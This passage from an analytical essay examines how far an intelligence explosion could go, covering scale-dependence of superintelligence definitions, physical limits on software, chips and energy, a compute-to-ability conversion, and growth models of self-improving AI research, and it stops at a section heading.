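Rescaling can't settle every disagreement, because some measures cover different work. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data show much shorter horizons on real research tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. He adds that those horizons, measured at an 80 percent success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If he is right, a thousandfold longer horizon on a benchmark could correspond to a much smaller gain in real research.

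### Which levels survive a change of scale

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that slopes and speed-ups in benchmark scores mean nothing unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. Hours and copies are natural units. A machine that does 1,000 hours of a person's thinking in one hour is a thousand times faster on any scale of intelligence, and the number of copies doesn't depend on the scale either. Rankings and effects are also independent of the scale, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which player is better or what the consequences are.

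| Proposed level | What it compares | What a change of scale does |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's AI+ | Rank | Nothing |
| Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage | Effects | Nothing |
| Loosemore and Goertzel's 1,000H, as speed | Hours of thought | Nothing |
| The same 1,000H, as depth of thought | Amount of intelligence | Changes the multiple |
| Son's 10 and 10,000 times | Amount of intelligence | Changes the multiple |
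| Kurzweil's billion | Calculations per second | Nothing, if it remains a count of hardware |
| Chalmers's AI++ | The size of two gaps | Can move the level a long way |
| AI Futures Project's ASI | Rarity in an imagined population | Nothing, if people keep the same ranking |

AI++ is harder to classify because it compares two gaps, and whether two gaps are equal depends on the scale used. Suppose a weak chess player is rated 1,600 and a strong one 2,400. In Elo points, a machine as far beyond the strong player as the strong player is beyond the weak one needs a rating of 3,200. In odds, the strong player is 100 times as strong as the weak one, so if the weak player's strength is 1, the gap is 99. Adding another 99 gives the machine a strength of 199, which is a rating of only about 2,520.

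The AI Futures Project's definition avoids some of this, because a machine would beat the same share of people on any test that ranks them in the same order. But "twice as far" depends on the bell curve used to convert that share into standard deviations, and a different curve would change how rare superintelligence is.

Thorstad's demand for a clear notion of intelligence also applies to the hypothesis he rejects. Without a unit, "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human" is too vague to be shown true or false. His other description, of machines able to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will, doesn't need a unit. To argue against it, a sceptic would have to show that machines couldn't gain that power, which can't be done by pointing to either linear growth in Elo ratings or exponential growth in the odds of winning.

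## How far software, chips and energy supply could improve

An intelligence explosion could run into several kinds of ceiling, and Ord lists six:

1. Intelligence itself has limits, because even a perfect reasoner can't know or do everything.
2. A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and machines would need a very long time to reach the others.
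3. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best possible program for the same computers.
5. The available training data may leave out things an AI needs to learn, such as skills that people can't put into words.
6. The first AI in the series may have a weakness that stalls the process before it reaches any other ceiling.

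Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might end well below the limits of intelligence itself. Two explosions could then end at different levels, for example because one began with neural networks and the other with some better kind of program. He says people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume instead that it would stop only at those limits, so they picture the final machines as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

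Ord puts no figures on these ceilings, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how far AI could progress before it reaches physical limits. They explain their working in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note that they call rough. They measure progress in effective compute, which can grow through better software, better chips and more chips. They set aside regulation and other human obstacles, and they say progress could slow long before it reaches those limits.

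### Software

Davidson and colleagues begin their software estimate by comparing the training of an AI system with a person's lifetime learning. They measure both in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training). They put human learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP, which a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach in about thirty years.

The estimate assumes the AI is trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, which is what a then-hypothetical GPT-6 would need if the step up from OpenAI's GPT-4 were as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations is as useful as one in a brain, the AI learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software efficiency could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude. Closing that gap would have the same effect on training as 100,000 times more computing power. The less efficiently the first human-level AI learns, the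 more software alone could improve it.

The brain is not a perfect learner either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, lists possible improvements on human learning, with a guess at the size of each.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
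| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and the high figures to about 90 trillion, or 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they lowered the top of the range by a factor of ten thousand, to 10 orders of magnitude.

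Adding the 5 orders of magnitude between the AI and the brain gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Davidson and colleagues mostly use 12, but the summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* uses 13, which comes from an earlier range of 4 to 12 for the gains beyond the brain. A reader later noticed that the high figures multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, not 12. Davidson corrected the total but kept 10 as his upper figure.

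The largest item in the table, the gain from better balancing training data against model size, also has the clearest argument behind it. Research on language models suggests that a given amount of training computation is best used when the model learns from about twenty pieces of data for each parameter, an adjustable number in the network. If synapses are the brain's parameters, it has about 10¹⁴ of them. A person who takes in one piece of data a second for thirty years gets only about 10⁹ pieces, and would need more than 60 million years to reach twenty per synapse. Davidson and Houlden report a calculation that a model trained in the ideal proportions could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computing. Their range for this item starts at a factor of ten because the ideal proportions for a brain might be quite different.

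The items on data assume that somebody can produce the data. One reader objected that much recent progress came from using up the text already on the internet, which adding more researchers can't repeat. Davidson agreed that this was among the biggest weaknesses of his model. He replied that AI systems would have to make their own training material, and that this might work much better if designed to teach practical skills, which the internet teaches poorly. Nobody knows how much progress AI-made material would allow, and Ord's ceiling on training data would apply to it.

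The history of AI provides a weak check on the software estimate. According to Davidson and Houlden, Epoch AI found that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and found no example of a much larger gain. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would be far larger. But Epoch measured how much computing developers needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whereas the software estimate concerns how much ability they could get from a fixed amount of computing. There is probably more room for the second kind of gain, since even perfect software couldn't make a pocket calculator as capable as a top scientist. When a reader raised this point, Davidson agreed that it weakened the case against a high limit.

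### Whether 2026 models test the 10²⁹ assumption

Leading developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum analysis, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, which it says is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It projects about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 2028 model. If these figures are right, the assumed training run is nearly 80 times larger than the 2026 run and five times larger than the 2028 run.

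A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP may still be possible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* projects enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The forecast is older, and it doesn't show that any developer will pay for such a run.

The assumption is about how much computing the first AI to match top human experts will need, so these figures don't test it. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would be evidence against it only if the model could do everything a top researcher can. In that case, the gap to human learning would be about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and software would have room to improve by about 10 instead of 12.

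### Chips

Davidson and colleagues measure chips by the FLOP they perform per joule of energy. Epoch's estimate is that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient, which is a little over 2 orders of magnitude. To see how far other kinds of chip might go, they turn to Landauer's limit, a result in physics that sets the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Forethought's note has the arithmetic:

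1. One joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
2. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases 8. Allowing a few more for the steps in between brings this to about 10.
3. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
4. Today's chips manage about 10¹³. They could therefore improve by a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the note rounds down to 6.

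The second step is the weakest. A conventional circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. If each operation erased 300 bits instead of 10, the room for improvement would fall to about 5 orders of magnitude.

Computers could also become more efficient than Landauer's limit at room temperature allows. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. The limit is also proportional to absolute temperature, so a computer at a hundredth of room temperature could do a hundred times as many operations per joule, but on Earth the energy needed for cooling would cancel the benefit.

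Davidson estimates that the brain performs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, slightly more than today's chips. On his figures, the physical limit on efficiency is also nearly 6 orders of magnitude above the brain. This supports Chalmers's view that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to a physical maximum, at least for energy use.

### Chip production and energy

Davidson and colleagues estimate the limit on the number of chips from the energy available to run them. In early 2025, data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips used roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total. This share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy the economy captures by about 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000,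 or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and colleagues round down to 5.

The world uses electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 terawatts, so 3,000 times as much would be about 10,000 terawatts. Roughly 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, so solar panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover nearly half the planet, oceans included. If the multiple refers to all energy use, such panels couldn't supply enough even if they covered the whole planet. The 5 orders of magnitude are therefore close to the most that sunlight on Earth could provide, and people would presumably want some of the land for other uses long before reaching that limit.

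Another source of energy would not easily get around this, because nearly all the energy computers use becomes heat that the planet has to radiate into space. Solar panels mostly use energy the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but 10,000 terawatts from nuclear fusion would warm the planet about five times as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Machines in space would avoid both problems. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, and Davidson and colleagues allow another factor of a billion, or 9 orders of magnitude, for capturing all of it. The Sun's output is well known, but the estimate leaves open whether anyone could surround the Sun with collectors and find enough material for the chips.

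These limits can be used to test some of the largest levels that others have proposed. Kurzweil forecasts that the new computers made in 2045 will together perform 10³⁵ calculations per second. Even at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, they would need about 3,300 terawatts, nearly a thousand times the electricity the world uses now. If each operation erased a bit, De Garis's handheld artilect, at 10⁴⁰ bits a second, would need almost 200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and his asteroid-sized machine would need the output of about 90,000 Suns. Ordinary computing can't reach these levels, though reversible computing might.

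### The totals

Davidson and colleagues add the limits together for three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own software. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots build the chip factories too.

| Kind of explosion | Orders of magnitude, with 12 for software | With 13 for software |
|---|---|---|
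| Software | 12 | 13 |
| AI-technology | 18 | 19 |
| Full-stack, using energy on Earth | 23 | 24 |
| Full-stack, using the Sun's whole output | 32 | 33 |

The totals combine inputs of very different quality.

| Input | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in a human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ FLOP | A rough estimate from neuroscience |
| Computing to train the first AI at top human level | 10²⁹ FLOP | An assumption about future models |
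| Gains beyond the brain | 4 to 10 orders of magnitude | Mostly guesses |
| Bits one joule can erase | 3 × 10²⁰ | Physics |
| Bits erased per operation | 10 | A rough guess, probably low for ordinary circuits |
| Efficiency of today's chips | 10¹³ FLOP per joule | Measurement |
| Growth in AI's share of electricity | 100 times | A judgement about the economy |
| Growth in energy from sunlight on Earth | 3,000 times | Physics for the sunlight, a guess for how much people would capture |
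| Further growth from the Sun's whole output | A billion times | Physics for the output, with no account of the engineering |

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Kurzweil's usual estimate is ten times higher than the one used to get 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime of learning, and his estimate for a detailed simulation of the brain is ten thousand times higher. With the highest estimate, a lifetime of learning would take 10²⁸ FLOP, and the gap between the brain and the assumed AI would shrink from 5 orders of magnitude to 1.

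Physics sets clearer limits on chips and energy supply than on software. Chips and energy are also slower to change. Davidson and colleagues note that developers take about three months to train a new leading model, while a new chip factory takes years to build. A software explosion could therefore come first and move fastest. Software must have some limit, because any fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of programs and one of them must be the best, but this argument doesn't show how good that program would be.

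A total of 33 orders of magnitude may amount to only about eleven jumps in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if AI used all the Sun's energy. Davidson and colleagues say that in recent years each such jump has taken about 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If that continued, software would have room for about four more jumps, better chips for two, and more chips for two to five.

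### Why the later estimate for software is 6 to 16

Davidson and Houlden start from a different AI, one that would fully automate AI research, so that a company could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They assume training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the earlier figure, which makes it 4 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Because the training compute and the brain's computing power are both uncertain, they widen the 4 to a range of 2 to 6. They then add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for gains beyond the brain and use the total, 6 to 16, in a simulation of how an explosion would slow down.

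This range has a midpoint of 11, so it differs from the estimate of 12 or 13 mainly in showing more of the uncertainty. Davidson and Houlden also convert the range into years. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, however quickly AI makes that progress.

One reader objected in an online discussion that Davidson and Houlden's paper contained no evidence about the limits that determine how big an intelligence explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden guess, for instance, that fundamentally better learning algorithms might bring a gain of 3 to 30 times. The reader asked why the gain couldn't be 300 times, or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain it. The same question applies to the estimated gain of up to 300 times from better teaching material. The reader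 worried that people would mistake a long paper with equations and simulations for a well-supported forecast.

Davidson conceded that the item for better algorithms covered every improvement not listed elsewhere and was especially ungrounded. He had asked various people with relevant expertise to guess at the gains, and he agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the paper. He added warnings to the text, including one that some of the gains could plausibly exceed the upper estimates.

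But he said the paper did have some evidence. He pointed to its estimate of the gap between AI training and human learning, to the items whose reasoning was shown, such as the brain's shortage of data, and to the experts' answers, which identified several large gains when they might have identified none. He also argued that 10 orders of magnitude is a lot by the standards of past technology, and that research might become too hard well before AI got that far.

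Davidson's defence supports the bottom of the range better than the top. The shortage of data alone makes it quite likely that AI could learn much more efficiently than people do. His points about past technology and harder research are reasons to doubt that AI would reach a distant limit, but they don't show where that limit is. The paper doesn't rule out 20 orders of magnitude or more, so 16 is more a limit on what the simulation covers than a ceiling on possible improvement. Another reader made a similar point, noting that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson thought it reasonable to allow up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain instead of 10, though 16 seemed too high to him.

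### What a million-fold increase would mean for minds

These totals don't measure how able the machines would be. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a June 2025 Redwood Research post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that each tenfold gain from better software could give 3 times as many copies of the AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able on the scale of human professionals.

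Six such tenfold gains make a million-fold increase. The number of copies grows about 1,000-fold (3⁶ is 729), speed grows about 4-fold, and ability rises by 7.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt guesses that when AI first fully automates AI research, a company might run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each nearly as good as the best human researchers. After a million-fold increase, it would have 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, which equals 4 billion people in hours of thought. Each copy would be about 6 standard deviations above the best human researchers, because it started slightly below them.

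Davidson and Houlden use this conversion and say that the gap between each AI and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and the median one. That multiple depends on who counts as the top expert. Greenblatt puts the best person in a profession of two million about 5 standard deviations above the median, so an AI lead of 6 standard deviations would be only 1.2 times that gap. He puts the best few employees at a single AI company 3 standard deviations above the median employee, so the same lead would be twice the gap. It would be three times the gap if the top expert were only 2 standard deviations above the median, which is roughly the best of every 44 people.

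The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. Whether a million-fold increase would be enough to meet that definition depends on the group the best human is chosen from. It would be more than enough if the group is 44 people, about enough if it is one company, and well short if it is a whole profession.

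Greenblatt bases his figure of 1.2 standard deviations on several rough comparisons. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams designed for people. In programming contests, OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests a higher figure of 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. He describes his figure as a bit above 1 "with huge error bars".

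Nobody has tested the conversion above the human level, but extending it to the physical limits gives a sense of scale. The table uses the totals based on 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement.

| Increase in effective compute | Copies | Thinking speed | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 730 times | 4 times | 7 standard deviations |
| 12 (all software gains) | 530,000 times | 15 times | 14 standard deviations |
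| 18 (with the best chips) | 390 million times | 55 times | 22 standard deviations |
| 23 (with all the sunlight on Earth) | 94 billion times | 170 times | 28 standard deviations |
| 32 (with the whole Sun) | About 2 million billion times | 1,300 times | 38 standard deviations |

In Greenblatt's division of effective compute, most of the increase goes to running more copies of the AI. An AI that starts at 50 times human speed would then need about 13 more orders of magnitude of effective compute to think 1,000 times as fast as a person, which is Loosemore and Goertzel's 1,000H if the H refers to speed. That is roughly all the room for improvement that Davidson and colleagues expect software to have. A developer who cared more about speed could get there sooner by accepting fewer copies or less ability.

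The ability column is the least reliable. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median, so no human population, however large, would include anyone at the higher figures. He also warns that returns to extra ability might fall sharply just beyond the human range, even in fields where the best people are far more productive than average people.

Some abilities may not improve with effective compute at all. Developers have recently improved AI largely by training it on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Ord points out that a system with today's design might stop improving at tasks without such a check, even with unlimited effective compute. It could then far surpass any human at mathematics and programming but still be worse than some people at other work.

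## When self-improvement stops accelerating

Physical limits cap how capable AI can become, but self-improvement could slow almost to a stop long before reaching them. How far it gets depends on how its pace changes as machines become more capable. Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe that pace with a growth formula, and the choice of formula largely determines how far the modeled explosion goes.

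### Growth formulas that have no top

In the formula Ord describes as standard, capability grows at a rate of k × Aᵐ, where A is the machine's capability, k is a constant, and m sets how strongly capability feeds back into growth. (Ord calls the exponent r, but most authors use that letter for the returns to software research.) If m is 0, doubling capability leaves the rate unchanged, and capability grows linearly. If m is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. If m is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

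The table shows how long a machine would take to climb from a level of 1 if it started out gaining 1 a year.

| m | Kind of growth | Time to 1,000 times | Time to a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Square root of time | 500,000 years | 500 billion years |
| 0 | Linear | 1,000 years | A million years |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 61 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 7 years | 14 years |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 9 hours short of a year | 32 seconds short of a year |

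None of these curves has an upper limit, because the formula gives a rate above zero at every level. Ord's table goes down to an m of −999, where growth is almost imperceptible but never stops. He points out that diminishing returns can't halt growth in models of this kind, and that this is a by-product of their simple formula. In practice, the slower curves might as well have a limit. The formula doesn't set one, but if we choose a cutoff of a hundred years, the machine would reach about 14 times its starting level if m is −1, 101 times if m is 0, and 2,600 times if m is 0.5.

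In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of hyperbolic growth, which Ord retells. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI did the research behind these gains, each doubling would also double the AI's research speed, so the next would take half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. A thousandfold gain comes about 34 hours before that point, and a millionfold gain two minutes before it.

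Bostrom's model starts from a different equation, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals "optimisation power" (the effort put into improving the machine) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the machine is to improve). In the model, intelligence grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit a case in which people contribute a constant effort, the machine's own effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. Growth is explosive because the effort increases while the machine becomes easier to improve.

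Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers what happens if recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, rises with intelligence. If it rises linearly, as optimisation power does, the two effects cancel and intelligence ends up growing at a steady rate. Benthall's claim that Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility is too strong, since Thorstad notes that Bostrom expects diminishing returns for brain emulations. Benthall is right that steady growth would not be an explosion, but it would not set an upper limit on intelligence either.

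Growth stops completely only if recalcitrance becomes infinite, and Benthall looks for places where it might. He concentrates on prediction, which he treats as updating the probabilities of hypotheses as data come in. A machine can make this calculation more accurate until it is perfect, and faster until it reaches the hardware's limit. It can't use intelligence to improve its starting probabilities, because by definition they don't come from data. The remaining way to improve is to gather more data, and Benthall sets no limit on that. His limits hold for a single machine on fixed hardware, but they matter less in a series of machines, because a designer can test several learning methods on past data and build the best one into the successor. He doesn't estimate how far above human level the limits are.

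According to Ord, Kurzweil prefers a slower equation, in which the rate of growth is proportional to A × log A. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became a little more productive as their number grew, because they could use one another's results. A would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. If it rises from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. Kurzweil rejected the hyperbolic version because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world". That is a good reason to reject a curve that reaches infinity, but his own curve also passes every finite level, so it doesn't show where growth would end.

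### Gains that shrink fast enough to have a limit

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a machine that improves itself forever but never exceeds twice its starting intelligence. This happens if the first gain is half the starting level and each later gain is half the one before. If the first improvement instead made the machine ten times as intelligent, and later gains still halved, the limit would be 19 times the starting level.

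Capability can keep growing without a mathematical limit even if each generation gains less than the last, but the practical limit may still be very low. Suppose the gains were a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the starting level. Capability would eventually pass any given level, but it would take about 12,400 generations to reach ten times the starting level and about 10⁴³ to reach a hundred times.

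Walsh expects diminishing returns because AI systems have tended to improve quickly at first and then stall. He cites what Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", which is that people need ever more specialised knowledge as they understand a subject better. He also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself.

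That was a fair description in 2016 but is less accurate now. Ord cites AI systems that have since found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Walsh's halving series is only an illustration, and he gives no evidence that gains in AI shrink that quickly. He argued against runaway growth, but he still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

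### Thorstad's case that growth will fade

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion must show that fast growth will last while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, which is much harder than showing that growth is fast now. He cites world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to population data and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the UN projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

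A hyperbolic curve can fit past population growth and still predict future growth badly. But population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, not because they hit a physical limit. The closest equivalent for AI is Chalmers's suggestion that people or machines might decide not to build more capable successors.

Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and none are put back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in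 semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, so chip makers kept up the usual pace of improvement only by spending far more on research.

He adds that the problem lies in the subject, not the researchers, so replacing people with machines won't remove it. Bottlenecks make the problem worse, because if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast.

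Thorstad also argues that ordinary exponential growth would be too slow, since even doubling every two years takes 20 years to produce a thousandfold increase. But slow growth doesn't limit the level intelligence eventually reaches. If the doubling continued, intelligence would reach a million times its starting level in 40 years and a billion times in 60. A bottleneck that limits the pace to ten times today's wouldn't set a maximum level either. Only falling research productivity could stop growth at a low level. The outcome depends on how quickly productivity falls compared with how quickly the number of AI researchers grows.

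### Whether AI researchers can outrun falling returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers.

In the "fizzle" example, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The first takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, while the number of researchers only doubles each time. The doublings therefore take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. In the "explosion" example, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Research gets harder in both examples, but progress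 slows only when each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

The returns to software research, r, express the same comparison as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the fizzle r is about 0.6, and in the explosion it is about 1.7.

Thorstad's semiconductor example also supports the other side. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson report similar ratios, about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the chips used in AI. Research on chips became much less productive, but a workforce that doubled each time chip capacity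 did would have more than made up for it. A real workforce of AI systems would also need factories and laboratories, which are harder to double.

For software, the best estimate comes from Epoch AI's study of image recognition between 2012 and 2022, which gives an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for some other kinds of software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably between 1 and 4 today. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if AI companies' computing power stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power each year to test their ideas.

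In Forethought's follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden show how they get from 1.4 to their own central estimate.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Researchers can also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
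| Developers use up more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

A small change to one step can move the result to the other side of 1. The second row multiplies r by 2, a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate from 1.2 to almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5. To allow for such errors, Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60 percent chance that progress speeds up.

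Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's example of Turing applies here too. An r measured over ten years of research doesn't show what r will be after software has improved a billionfold. Eth and Davidson agree that r can't stay above 1 forever and must fall to 0 at the physical limit, where more research brings no further gain. Conceding this is a better reply to Thorstad than the estimates alone, because it lets them ask how far software could improve before r falls below 1.

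An r below 1 would still allow fast progress for a while. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year. At the same r, a thousandfold improvement would take about four and a half years, a millionfold improvement about 90 years, and 12 orders of magnitude more than 30,000 years. Thorstad describes this effect when he says that a small rate of decline becomes very large over many cycles. The formula sets no upper limit on improvement, but progress would soon be too slow to matter.

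### Where acceleration ends in Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress at an AI company after AI takes over all of its research, assuming the company's computing power stays the same. Progress first jumps to a higher speed because the company suddenly has far more researchers. Better software then adds still more research labour, and whether the pace rises or falls depends on r. They run the simulation many times with inputs drawn from these ranges.

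| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the speed of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain in speed from doubling the number of AI researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

The size of the initial jump is uncertain. In a survey, five AI researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, which Davidson and Houlden convert to a factor of about 10 for software alone. Other methods gave factors of 15 to 28 for AI of similar ability. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value partly because less capable AI systems will already have made some of the easier improvements.

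The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that software alone will bring at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten. A year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute. Allowing time to retrain each new AI system barely changes the results. If AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to about 30 percent, though Davidson and Houlden also use higher values for r and a higher ceiling in that version. They say thirty years of progress in one would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement or an entirely new way of building AI.

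The ceiling affects progress long before software reaches it. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches 0 at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating when r reaches 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance, using the value of r at the start. The middle values of their ranges give the following results, which are simple arithmetic and do not appear in their paper:

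1. r starts at 1.2 and falls to 0 over 11 orders of magnitude, losing about 0.11 with each one.
2. After 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a sixth of the distance, r reaches 1 and progress stops accelerating. It is then less than a third faster than just after the initial jump.
3. After about 3.4 orders of magnitude, the pace is back to where it was just after the jump. Getting this far takes less than a year.
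4. Somewhere between 6 and 8 orders of magnitude, progress becomes slower than it was when people did the research. The last order of magnitude before the ceiling would take centuries at least.

When self-improvement doesn't accelerate, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds little. Software improves by a factor of thousands quickly and by a factor of millions more slowly, then practically stops several orders of magnitude below the ceiling of 11 orders of magnitude. AI would therefore not reach that ceiling within a human lifetime unless more computing power or a new method restarted the process.

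Acceleration lasts much longer if r starts higher. The table shows how many orders of magnitude software would improve before it ended.

| r at the start | Ceiling 6 away | Ceiling 11 away | Ceiling 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

All these figures assume that r falls evenly, and there is no evidence that it does. Davidson and Houlden say the assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because many improvements require enormous experiments, or they might stay about the same until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. How r falls can matter more than where the ceiling is. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration would continue for about 10 orders of magnitude in the second case, compared with 1.8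 if r falls evenly.

### Erdil and Barnett's doubt

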